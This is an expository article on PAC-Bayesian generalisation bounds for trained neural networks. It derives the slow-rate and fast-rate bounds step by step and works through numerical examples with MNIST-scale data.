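# Slow-rate and fast-rate PAC-Bayesian bounds for trained neural networks

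## What a PAC-Bayesian bound says about a trained network

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a trained classifier's error on new data. The limit depends on the classifier's error on the training examples and a measure of how far training moved it from a reference chosen beforehand, both of which can be computed from the training run. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's phrase for a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayesian" refers to the theorem's two probability distributions, a prior and a posterior, although the theorem does not require Bayes' rule.

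We cannot tell from a neural network's training error alone how often it will misclassify new images, or how confident to be in an estimate of that rate. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits after randomly assigning each image one of two labels. It reached a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%, no better than chance. A network with the same architecture, trained on the true labels, had a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 1.8%.

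The usual way to estimate a network's error on new images is to train it on some of the available images and measure its error on the rest. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, call the resulting guarantee perfectly valid, but it leaves less data for training, since practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35 percent for the test. A PAC-Bayesian bound gives a guarantee using the training examples themselves.

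### Losses and assumptions

A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is an error rate. The training loss, L̂, is the average loss over the n examples that enter the bound. The population loss, L, also called the risk, is the expected loss on a fresh example. L cannot be observed because the distribution that produces the examples is unknown. The test loss, an average over examples not used in training, estimates L.

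The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, and the new data to come from that same distribution. A guarantee computed on one bank's cheques therefore no longer holds if the cheques start to come from another country with different handwriting. The loss must also lie between 0 and 1. If it were unbounded, a very rare example with an enormous loss could dominate L and never appear among the n examples. The cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers is unbounded, so researchers clip and rescale it before using it in a bound.

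### Why counting weights fails

For a single network fixed before anyone looks at the data, the guarantee is easy. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

L ≤ L̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The confidence parameter δ is the probability that the bound fails because the sample is unrepresentative. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.005, so a training error of 2% would guarantee an error of at most 2.5% on new data.

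This no longer holds after training, because training uses the data to choose the network. If it chooses among M candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). The extra ln M accounts for the choice and is small for a short list. In an example from *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021), the best of 100 classifiers has an error of 0.26 on 1,000 training examples, and its error on new data is below 0.322 at 95% confidence.

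Alquier then does the same for a small two-layer network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1, which gives 2^1,000,100 possible networks. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, the formula gives a ceiling of about 5.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this ceiling carries no information. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from the formula but is equally uninformative.) Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and also use the word for a bound below 1 that is no better than random guessing. With a million examples, the ceiling would still be 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing randomly between the network's two classes.

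Ordinary networks have real-valued weights, so there are infinitely many candidates, and theorists replace ln M with a measure of the whole family's capacity. The best-known measure is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights, as Dziugaite and Roy point out, so a bound built on it needs at least as many examples as weights to drop below 1. With 784-pixel images, a first layer of 72 units has 56,448 weights, more than their 55,000 training images. Their network with the 1.8% test error had 471,000 weights, and the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million.

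Sharper counting would not help, because a guarantee that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training loss must hold for every data distribution, including one with coin-flip labels. The network trained on coin-flip labels had a training error of 0.7% and was wrong on half of new images. Any such guarantee must therefore allow for 50% error at that training loss, even for the network that does well on new images. A bound can differ between the two networks only if it depends on the weights that training found.

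### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

PAC-Bayesian bounds do this by replacing ln M with a distance between two distributions over weights. The analyst fixes the prior, P, without looking at the examples used to compute the bound. Training produces the posterior, Q. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) warn against reading these terms in their Bayesian sense, because the prior is a reference distribution and the posterior doesn't have to be derived from it through a likelihood. For neural networks, Q is most often a Gaussian with a mean and a spread for every weight.

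The guarantee then applies to a randomised network, which draws a fresh set of weights from Q for each prediction. From here on, L̂ and L are that network's losses, averaged over the draws. This is an odd network to certify, since almost everyone who deploys a network uses one fixed set of weights. The bound is stated this way because of the distance.

That distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln(Q/P), in units called nats. Take just two networks, A and B, with a prior of one half on each. If training moves the weight to 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the divergence is

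0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the posterior puts all its mass on A, its KL divergence from the prior is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the prior had given A only 1%, the divergence would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and if it had given A nothing, the divergence would be infinite. When the prior makes M networks equally likely and the posterior picks one of them, the divergence is ln M, so the counting argument is a special case.

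Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that selecting a good classifier can add little to a PAC-Bayesian bound when the prior already gives that classifier substantial weight. In their example, two classifiers have equal prior weight, and on 500 examples one makes no mistakes while the other is wrong half the time. The prior's average error on these examples is 0.25, but with δ = 0.05 the bound on the posterior's error is 0.062. The KL divergence of 0.69 nats between posterior and prior contributes only 0.007 of this, and the rest comes from the small sample and the confidence level.

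For a Gaussian prior and posterior in which every weight varies independently, the KL divergence is the sum of the individual weights' contributions. Weights whose distributions are unchanged by training add nothing, however many there are. A weight whose mean moves by m while its standard deviation stays at σ adds m²/(2σ²). If all 471,000 weights of Dziugaite and Roy's network moved by a twentieth of σ, the total would be about 590 nats, which is modest relative to 60,000 examples. Narrowing a weight's standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8 nats even if its mean doesn't move, and doing so for every weight would add about 850,000 nats and make the bound vacuous. Fixing a weight exactly makes the divergence infinite, so the basic theorem applies to a randomised network and not a single one. Because narrow distributions add so much to the divergence, a good bound also needs a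 network that tolerates noise in its weights.

### A slow-rate and a fast-rate bound

The divergence enters the bounds through the complexity term,

K = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The logarithm is small. At n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 it is 9.2 nats, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only 3.9 more. For a neural network, K is therefore only slightly larger than the divergence per training example.

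With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, and for every posterior Q at once,

slow-rate: L ≤ L̂ + √(K/2)

fast-rate: L ≤ 2·L̂ + 2·K.

The slow-rate bound adds the square root of half the complexity to the training loss, and the fast-rate bound doubles both the training loss and the complexity and adds them without a root. Both appear in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who take the slow-rate form from McAllester's bound and the fast-rate form from a bound by Thiemann and colleagues, here with its free parameter set to 1. Other versions have different constants. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Fast-Rate Loss Bounds via Conditional Information Measures with Applications to Neural Networks*, also distinguish the two families by the square root, and they identify the drawback of the fast rate as a constant larger than 1 in front of the training loss.

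Suppose the network's training loss and K are both 0.02. For 60,000 examples, this K means a divergence of about 1,190 nats. The slow-rate bound is then 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, and the fast-rate bound is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Both bounds are valid, but the lower one is more useful. If the training loss is 0.10 and K is unchanged, the slow-rate bound is lower, at 0.20 compared with 0.24.

The names refer to how quickly the bounds shrink as the number of examples, n, grows. If the divergence stayed at 1,190 nats while n went from 60,000 to 240,000, the complexity part of the slow-rate bound would halve, from 0.10 to 0.05, and that of the fast-rate bound would fall to a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.01. But more data usually lets training move further from the prior, and when the divergence grows in proportion to n, K stops shrinking and neither bound improves.

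The value such a formula gives for a particular network and data set is called a certificate. Here the certificate of 0.08 means that the randomised network is wrong on at most 8% of new examples on average, unless the 60,000 examples were an unlucky draw, which happens at most one time in twenty.

### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Most of the certificates in this literature are computed on two datasets of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. MNIST (LeCun et al., 1998) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in ten classes, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) is a replacement for MNIST that uses product photographs from the online shop Zalando, and its ten classes include T-shirts, trousers, coats and ankle boots. It has the same image size, file format and training/test split, so researchers can switch to it by changing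 only the download address.

Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) notes that clothes have more complex shapes and textures than digits. Xiao and colleagues report that a network with one hidden layer of 100 units correctly classifies 97% of the MNIST test images and 87.1% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. That gap is useful for comparing bounds, because the constant in front of L̂ matters more when the training loss is not close to zero.

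Xiao and colleagues attribute MNIST's popularity to its size, which lets researchers test an algorithm quickly. Speed matters more than usual here because computing a certificate means running the training set through many random draws of the weights. Certificates on MNIST are not always comparable, because the task can differ. Dziugaite and Roy merged the ten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained on 55,000 images. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5 on their task and 0.9 on the ten-class task, so the threshold at which a certificate becomes vacuous also differs.

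### Origin and order of work

PAC-Bayesian theory dates from the late 1990s. Alquier credits Shawe-Taylor and Williamson with an early PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator, and McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees for an arbitrary prior and offered them as an alternative to the VC dimension. Langford and Caruana (2001) first applied the idea to neural networks, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. Their networks had two hidden units and 100 or 200 training cases, and they added about as much Gaussian noise to each weight as they could without greatly increasing the training error. The resulting bounds were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best existing neural-network bound. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than examples in 2017.

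To compute a certificate today, researchers generally choose a bound, choose a prior, train the posterior, evaluate the bound, and judge the result, usually against what a held-out test would have given. They have to choose the prior before looking at the examples that enter L̂, because the proof treats the prior as fixed while those examples vary. Training the posterior can use the same examples, and can even minimise the bound itself, because the bound holds for every posterior Q simultaneously.

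## Deriving the slow-rate bound

The following derivation of the slow-rate bound is shorter than McAllester's original proof. It follows Hellström and Durisi, in *Corrections to "Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density"*. The assumptions about the loss, the examples and the prior are those of the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

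L ≤ L̂ + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

This is the slow-rate bound L̂ + √(K/2) from the previous section, except that the logarithm lacks a factor of 2 and n − 1 replaces n.

### One network with fixed weights

If a network's weights w are chosen before the training data are seen, its training loss L̂(w) is an average of n independent losses, each between 0 and 1 with expected value L(w). The gap Δ(w) = L(w) − L̂(w) therefore has mean zero, and its size depends on which examples were drawn.

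A mean-zero random variable X is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy s² if E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every real number λ. A Gaussian variable with variance s² satisfies this with equality, so the condition limits how often X can be very large. A variable that always lies in an interval of length 1 has variance proxy 1/4 after its mean is subtracted, and averaging n independent variables of this kind divides the proxy by n (Hellström and Durisi, 2020, *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*). The gap Δ(w) therefore has variance proxy 1/(4n), which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0029 for n = 30,000.

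The proof needs a statement about the square of the gap:

E[exp(2(n − 1)Δ(w)²)] ≤ √n.

To bound the average of exp(2(n − 1)Δ(w)²) over the data, we introduce a standard Gaussian variable g that is independent of the data. For any number t, the average of exp(tg) over g is exp(t²/2). Setting t = 2√(n − 1)·Δ(w) makes this exp(2(n − 1)Δ(w)²), so we can work with exp(tg), whose exponent is linear in the gap. With g held fixed, the sub-Gaussian condition implies that the average of exp(tg) over the data is at most exp((n − 1)g²/(2n)). Averaging this over g gives 1/√(1 − (n − 1)/n) = √n, which is the bound.

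The factor is n − 1 because the last average would be infinite with n. For n = 30,000, the ceiling √n is about 173. The exponential is usually far smaller. For a network that is wrong half the time, it stays below 7 on about 95% of data sets. The ceiling is high because very rare data sets have large gaps, which add so much to the average once they are squared and exponentiated.

### Averaging over the prior

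The inequality holds for each network separately, so it also holds on average over networks drawn from the prior. Since P does not depend on the data, the two averages can be taken in either order. Define

ξ = the average of exp(2(n − 1)Δ(w)²) over w drawn from P.

The value of ξ depends on the data set, and its average over data sets is at most √n. We can't compute ξ because it contains the unknown L(w), but the proof uses only this bound on its average.

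If the analyst chooses the prior after seeing the data, the step that swaps the averages fails. For example, the network that Dziugaite and Roy trained on coin-flip labels had a training error of 0.7%. If an analyst used a narrow distribution around its final weights as both posterior and prior, the KL divergence would be zero. With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula would then put the error on new data below about 1.6%, even though the network's test error was 50.8%.

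### Changing from the prior to the posterior

So far the averages are over the prior, and the bound is about the posterior. The change-of-measure inequality connects them. For any function φ of the weights and any posterior Q,

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ)],

where E_Q and E_P are averages over weights drawn from Q and from P.

The proof takes two lines. If KL(Q‖P) is infinite there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, rewrite the average over P as an average over Q by weighting each network by P/Q. This can only lose networks to which Q gives no probability, and their contributions are positive, so

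ln E_P[exp(φ)] ≥ ln E_Q[(P/Q)·exp(φ)] = ln E_Q[exp(φ − ln(Q/P))].

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is therefore at least E_Q[φ] − E_Q[ln(Q/P)], where E_Q[ln(Q/P)] is KL(Q‖P) by definition.

The two-network example from the previous section had a prior of one half on each of A and B, a posterior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and a divergence of 0.37 nats. Let φ be 2 for A and 0 for B. The posterior average of φ is 1.8. The prior average of exp(φ) is 4.19, whose logarithm is 1.434, and adding the divergence gives 1.802. The two sides are nearly equal because this posterior is close to the best possible one. Alquier shows that they are equal when Q is proportional to P·exp(φ), which here would put 0.88 on A. A posterior entirely on A gives 2 on the left and 2.13 on the right.

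The inequality is usually named after Donsker and Varadhan. Alquier credits them with the general case and Kullback with the finite one. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that McAllester did not use their result. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003), McAllester reached the same inequality by choosing φ to maximise the posterior average, subject to an upper bound on the prior average of the exponential.

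Now set φ(w) = 2(n − 1)Δ(w)². The inequality becomes

2(n − 1)·E_Q[Δ(w)²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln ξ.

The average of Δ(w) under Q is L − L̂, the gap of the randomised network. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which is Jensen's inequality again, so

2(n − 1)·(L − L̂)² ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln ξ.

### One event for every posterior

The last inequality holds for every data set and every posterior, so only ξ remains to be bounded. Since ξ is non-negative and its average is at most √n, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds √n/δ with probability at most δ. With n = 30,000 and δ = 0.05, ξ is at most 3,464 on at least 95% of data sets. Replacing ln ξ by ln(√n/δ), dividing by 2(n − 1) and taking the square root gives the bound.

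ξ depends on the prior, the loss and the examples but not on the posterior, so training cannot affect whether a data set is one of the unlucky ones where the bound may fail. On any other data set, the bound holds for all posteriors at once. An analyst can therefore train on the same examples, try a hundred posteriors and keep the one with the lowest certificate, without correcting for the number tried. Choosing among a hundred priors does require a correction, because each prior has its own ξ and its own unlucky data sets.

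McAllester and *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) also apply Markov's inequality to an average over the prior, which does not involve the posterior. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, instead fixes one training procedure and applies Markov's inequality to a quantity that contains the posterior this procedure would choose. The result covers only that procedure, and Maurer extends it to all posteriors by considering a procedure that always picks the posterior with the largest violation.

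It is easy to get this wrong. A simpler proof uses an exponent λΔ(w), linear in the gap, with λ a number fixed in advance. Alquier's version gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

L ≤ L̂ + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The data sets on which the bound fails differ for each λ, so λ must be chosen before seeing the data. The best λ, √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), depends on the data through KL(Q‖P), so we cannot insert it to get a bound without the ln √n term. Hellström and Durisi made this mistake in their 2020 paper, where they chose λ within an event that held only for one fixed value. Their correction replaces the linear exponent with the squared one, which has no λ to choose, and adds the missing ln √n.

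At n = 30,000 that adds 5.2 nats, a small penalty next to the effect of a bad guess for λ. An analyst who fixed λ for a divergence of 300 nats and then trained to a divergence of 3,000 would get a bound 0.39 above the training loss, compared with 0.22 for the best λ.

### Where the square root comes from

Markov's inequality bounds the squared gap, so bounding the gap itself requires taking a square root. With a divergence of 300 nats and 30,000 examples, the bound on the squared gap is 0.0051 and the bound on the gap is 0.072, about 14 times as large. Hellström and Durisi trace the difference between slow-rate and fast-rate bounds to this step, because an exponent quadratic in the loss unavoidably leads to a slow rate, while a linear one allows a fast rate. Alquier's exponent above is also linear but still gives a slow rate once λ is tuned. The exponent in Hellström and Durisi's fast-rate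 proof differs in that it compares L with L̂ multiplied by a factor greater than 1.

The quadratic exponent comes from the variance proxy of 1/4, which is the variance of a fair coin flip and the largest possible for a loss between 0 and 1. This value is accurate for a network that is wrong half the time. The training error of such a network on 30,000 examples typically differs from the true error by about 0.003, and this gap shrinks only as 1/√n. A network that is wrong 2% of the time has a loss variance of about 0.02, a thirteenth of the worst case, and its typical gap is 0.0008. The first step of the proof uses 1/4 for both networks and so ignores this difference, which the binary-KL bound takes into account. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues accordingly describe the slow-rate training objective as sub-optimal when losses are small, as they are for most trained networks.

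Squaring also discards the sign of the gap, so the theorem limits both how far L can rise above L̂ and how far it can fall below it, although only the limit on the rise matters for a guarantee.

### The logarithmic term

McAllester's 2003 theorem has the same shape with a larger logarithm:

L ≤ L̂ + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

McAllester started from the tail bound for a single network, under which a gap of size x or more has probability at most 2·exp(−2nx²). He then found the distribution of gaps that satisfies this bound and maximizes the average of exp((2n − 1)Δ(w)²). The maximum is 4n, or 120,000 at n = 30,000, compared with 173 from the Gaussian argument above. The 2 in the formula is ln 4, about 1.4, rounded up. Robert Schapire had the idea of working with the squared gap throughout, and an earlier version of the theorem had a longer proof.

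For n of at least 8, Maurer reduced the ln(2n) term to ln(2√n), halving its dependence on n. The proof first shows that losses between 0 and 1 are never worse than losses that are exactly 0 or 1, and then computes the average for coin flips. Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular", but significant in terms of δ. With 10,000 examples, a bound that used to fail with probability 1 in 100 now fails with probability less than 1 in 10,000. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use Maurer's logarithm, which is the one in K.

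*Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (Yang, Sun and Roy, 2019) states McAllester's theorem in a third form, with ln(n/δ) over 2(n − 1). The table shows how much each version adds to the training loss at n = 30,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Version | Logarithmic term (nats) | Added at KL = 0 | Added at KL = 300 | Added at KL = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester | 15.3 | 0.0160 | 0.0725 | 0.2242 |
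| Yang and colleagues | 13.3 | 0.0149 | 0.0723 | 0.2241 |
| Maurer | 8.8 | 0.0121 | 0.0717 | 0.2239 |
| Hellström and Durisi | 8.2 | 0.0117 | 0.0717 | 0.2239 |

The versions of the bound differ noticeably only when training barely moves the weights. For neural networks, the divergence is usually in the hundreds or thousands of nats, and the choice of logarithmic term changes the certificate only in the third or fourth decimal place.

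The ln n term can be removed, but doing so has not been worthwhile. Yang and colleagues quote a bound by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari that has no ln n but multiplies the square root of KL/n by 4.5. At a divergence of 300 nats it would add 0.46, over six times as much as any row of the table. Maurer notes that, in general, bounds that shrink the logarithm by multiplying the divergence by a constant above 1 are worse whenever the divergence grows faster than ln n. He also shows that the exponential average for coin flips is at least √n, so a proof that eliminates the logarithm would need a completely different approach. He names Markov's inequality as the loosest step in his own proof.

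### The bound on 30,000 examples

With n = 30,000, δ = 0.05 and a training loss of 0.02, the bound is 0.02 + 0.072 = 0.092 for a divergence of 300 nats and 0.02 + 0.224 = 0.244 for 3,000 nats. Multiplying the divergence by ten slightly more than triples the added term. If training left the weights' distribution exactly at the prior, the bound would still add 0.012 to the training loss. The guarantee for one network fixed in advance adds 0.007, so covering every posterior loosens the bound by about half a percentage point even at zero divergence.

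On a two-class task, the bound for a network with no training error would become vacuous, at 0.5, when the divergence reached about 15,000 nats, or half a nat per example.

A posterior spread over many good networks has a lower divergence than one concentrated on a single network. McAllester gives this as the advantage of a randomised classifier. Suppose the prior is uniform over 2^1,000 networks. A posterior concentrated on one of them has a divergence of 693 nats, which adds 0.108 to the training loss in the bound. If 2^900 of the networks do equally well on the training data, a posterior spread evenly over those has a divergence of 69 nats, which adds 0.036.

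Halving the added term takes about four times as much data if the divergence stays fixed. With a divergence of 300 nats, going from 30,000 to 120,000 examples lowers the term from 0.0717 to 0.0359. Halving it exactly takes about 120,270 examples because the logarithm grows slightly with the number of examples. Halving it again would take roughly 480,000 examples, eight times the size of the MNIST training set.

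In practice the divergence usually grows with n. If it doubles from 300 to 600 nats when the data quadruple, the added term falls only to 0.050. If it grows in proportion to n, at 0.01 nats per example, the term is 0.0710 with 120,000 examples and 0.0707 with three million, and it cannot fall below √(0.01/2). If the divergence grows faster than n, as Hellström and Durisi point out, the bound gets worse as data are added.

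## Deriving the fast-rate bound

The fast-rate proof avoids the square root by comparing L with a multiple of L̂, which keeps the exponent linear in the losses. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, proved the bound in this form. Choose a number c > 0 before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

L ≤ (c·L̂ + K) / (1 − e^(−c)), with K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

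The logarithm in this K is smaller than the ln(2√n/δ) in the first section. For 30,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 3.0 nats instead of 8.8. The steps below are close to the short proof that *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) adapts from Catoni's.

### The exponent for one network

Take a network whose weights w do not depend on the data, and one example on which it has loss ℓ, between 0 and 1. The function exp(−cℓ) is convex in ℓ, so it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1:

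exp(−cℓ) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−c))·ℓ.

Averaging over examples turns ℓ into L(w). Since 1 − x ≤ exp(−x) for every x,

E[exp(−cℓ)] ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−c))·L(w) ≤ exp(−(1 − e^(−c))·L(w)).

For the zero-one loss, the first inequality is an equality because ℓ takes only the values 0 and 1. The second is nearly tight when the network is accurate. With c = 1, its two sides are 0.98736 and 0.98744 at an error rate of 2%, and 0.684 and 0.729 at an error rate of 50%.

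The n examples are independent, so the average of the product of their exponentials is the product of the averages. Multiplying and moving L(w) to the left gives

E[exp(n·((1 − e^(−c))·L(w) − c·L̂(w)))] ≤ 1.

The average here is at most 1, so it contributes ln 1 = 0 to the bound. In the slow-rate proof, the corresponding average could be as large as √n, which is why that bound contains ln √n.

### From one network to every posterior

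The rest of the proof repeats the slow-rate steps: averaging over the prior, Markov's inequality and the change of measure. On all but a fraction δ of data sets they give, for every Q,

n·((1 − e^(−c))·L − c·L̂) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

Dividing by n and by 1 − e^(−c) gives the bound. The exponent is linear in the losses, so its average over Q is exactly the expression in L and L̂, and no square root is needed.

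With c = 1, the divisor is 0.632 and the bound becomes L ≤ 1.58·L̂ + 1.58·K. For 30,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a training loss of 0.02 and a divergence of 300 nats, K is 0.0101 and the fast-rate bound is 0.048, compared with 0.092 for the slow-rate bound. If the divergence is 3,000 nats, the fast-rate bound is 0.190 and the slow-rate bound is 0.244.

For a fixed c, the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser of the right-hand side. It multiplies the prior probability of each w by exp(−c·n·L̂(w)) and rescales the result to sum to 1. A larger c concentrates the posterior on networks with low training loss.

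### The non-linear version

The step from 1 − x to exp(−x) is avoidable. If we keep the sharper expression 1 − (1 − e^(−c))·L(w), the exponent contains −ln(1 − (1 − e^(−c))·L(w)), which is convex in L(w). By Jensen's inequality its average over Q is at least its value at L, and solving for L gives

L ≤ (1 − exp(−c·L̂ − K)) / (1 − e^(−c)).

This is Catoni's bound in its original form, and the linear bound follows from it because 1 − exp(−x) is at most x. In the two examples above, Catoni's bound gives 0.047 instead of 0.048, and 0.179 instead of 0.190. The difference grows with the loss. If K were zero and the network were always wrong, Catoni's bound would be 1 and the linear bound 1.58.

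Catoni illustrates the formula with a single fixed classifier that is wrong on 20% of 1,000 examples. With c = 0.234, the formula bounds its error on new data by 0.2402 at 99% confidence. The square-root guarantee for one fixed network gives 0.248. The gain is modest because the variance at a 20% error rate is not far from the coin-flip variance that the slow-rate proof assumes.

When there are no training errors, L̂ is zero and its multiplier no longer matters, so c can go to infinity. The bound becomes L ≤ 1 − exp(−K), slightly below K. A posterior with a divergence of 300 nats and no errors on 30,000 training examples would have a certificate of 0.0100.

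Catoni also proved a version for a single network drawn once from Q and then kept, which is closer to how people deploy networks. It replaces KL(Q‖P) with the logarithm of Q/P at the drawn weights, and L̂ and L with that network's own losses. The guarantee is weaker because the probability 1 − δ covers the draw of the weights as well as the data, and because the bound holds for one training procedure chosen in advance, not for all posteriors at once.

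### The constants A and B

Every bound of this kind has the form L ≤ A·L̂ + B·K, where a single parameter sets both A and B. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu et al., 2020) states the linear bound from McAllester's tutorial using a parameter β between 0 and 1. The PAC-Bayes-λ inequality in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (Thiemann, Igel et al., 2016) uses a parameter λ between 0 and 2. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) proves a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all values of its parameter simultaneously.

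| Bound | A | B | Logarithm in K | Parameter may depend on the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni, linear form | c/(1 − e^(−c)) | 1/(1 − e^(−c)) | ln(1/δ) | No |
| McAllester, linear bound | 1/β | 1/(2β(1 − β)) | ln(1/δ) | No |
| Thiemann and colleagues | 1/(1 − λ/2) | 1/(λ(1 − λ/2)) | ln(2√n/δ) | Yes |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, linear form | c/(1 − e^(−c)) | 1/(1 − e^(−c)) | at most ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) | Yes |

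McAllester's constants equal those of Thiemann and colleagues under the substitution β = 1 − λ/2, so the two bounds differ only in the logarithm and in when the analyst may choose the parameter. Catoni's constants are smaller at every setting because they divide by 1 − e^(−c), which is larger than the c − c²/2 used in the other two bounds. At λ = 1, the bound of Thiemann and colleagues gives the 2·L̂ + 2·K of the first section.

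| c or λ | A, Catoni | B, Catoni | A, λ bound | B, λ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 10.51 | 1.05 | 10.53 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 4.52 | 1.14 | 4.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.54 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.93 | 1.29 | 4.00 | 2.67 |

Increasing λ beyond 1 worsens both constants of the λ bound, so the useful range is 0 to 1. In Catoni's bound, increasing c always raises A and lowers B towards 1.

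### Why A must exceed 1

A bound of the form L ≤ L̂ + B·K cannot hold with the same B for every n. Suppose a network chosen in advance has an error rate of 2%. On 30,000 examples, its training error has a standard deviation of about 0.0008, so on one data set in twenty it falls at least 0.0013 below the true rate. With zero divergence, K is ln(20)/30,000, or about 0.0001, so B must be at least 13 for the bound to hold with 95% probability. With three million examples, the shortfall is ten times smaller but K is a hundred times smaller, so B must be at least 133.

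Raising A solves this. The typical shortfall is about √(L/n), and for any h > 0

√(L/n) ≤ h·L/2 + 1/(2·h·n).

The first part is a fraction of the loss, which a larger A absorbs. The second part shrinks as 1/n, like K, and B absorbs it. A small h keeps A near 1 but makes B large. In Catoni's proof, the same requirement appears in the exponent. If the factor in front of L(w) were c instead of the smaller 1 − e^(−c), the average of the exponential would exceed 1 and grow exponentially with n.

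The drawback is that the linear bound has a floor. With c = 1 and a training loss of 0.02, it cannot fall below 0.032 however many examples there are, while the slow-rate bound can approach 0.02.

Letting c go to 0 removes the floor, since A tends to 1, but B grows like 1/c. Reducing the inflation of the training loss to 1% requires a c of about 0.02, which makes B about 50. In the example with 300 nats, the bound would then be 0.53. McAllester points out that there is little reason to go that far, because in the linear bound, stopping at the equivalent of c = 0.1 gives a bound at most 20/19 times as large as any smaller value would.

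An analyst could also choose a smaller c for a larger data set. When K is small compared with the training loss, the best value is roughly √(2K/L̂), which gives a bound of about L̂ + √(2·L̂·K). This bound has a square root, like the slow-rate bound, but with the training loss inside it. Under the non-linear bound, a training loss of one half gives approximately L̂ + √(K/2), which is the slow-rate bound, so the fast-rate form has no advantage for such a network once c is at its best value.

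### A second proof, and a flatness term

Yang and colleagues derived a bound of the same form with a different proof, which also fails at A = 1. Their proof uses Rademacher variables, random signs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The standard argument compares the training set with an imaginary second sample and attaches a random sign to each loss. Signs with mean zero lead to a term of order √(KL/n), and the usual step from an average to a high-probability statement adds another term of order 1/√n.

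Yang and colleagues subtract a positive constant from every random sign, which makes the signs negative on average, and bound the probability of a large gap directly. The shift comes from multiplying the training loss by 1 + a, with a > 0. If the shift is large enough, the average of the relevant exponential is at most 1, as in Catoni's proof. The argument fails when a = 0 because there is no shift. The result matches Catoni's bound up to constants, which they did not try to optimise.

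They then use the method to prove something new. For the zero-one loss, let S be the average, over the training examples, of the squared probability that the randomised network gets the example wrong. For constants a > 0 and h between 0 and 1, both chosen in advance, their theorem is

L ≤ L̂ + a·(L̂ − (1 − h²)·S) + (4/(C·n))·(3·KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + 5), with C = 2h⁴a/(1 + 16h²a).

Yang and colleagues call the first bracket flatness. If all the networks drawn from Q make the same mistakes, each example's error probability is 0 or 1, S equals L̂, and the bracket shrinks to h²·L̂. The bound therefore inflates the training loss less when the posterior's networks agree on the training data. Yang and colleagues argue that, with the same a in both bounds, theirs is tighter than Catoni's once there are enough examples, provided S does not vanish.

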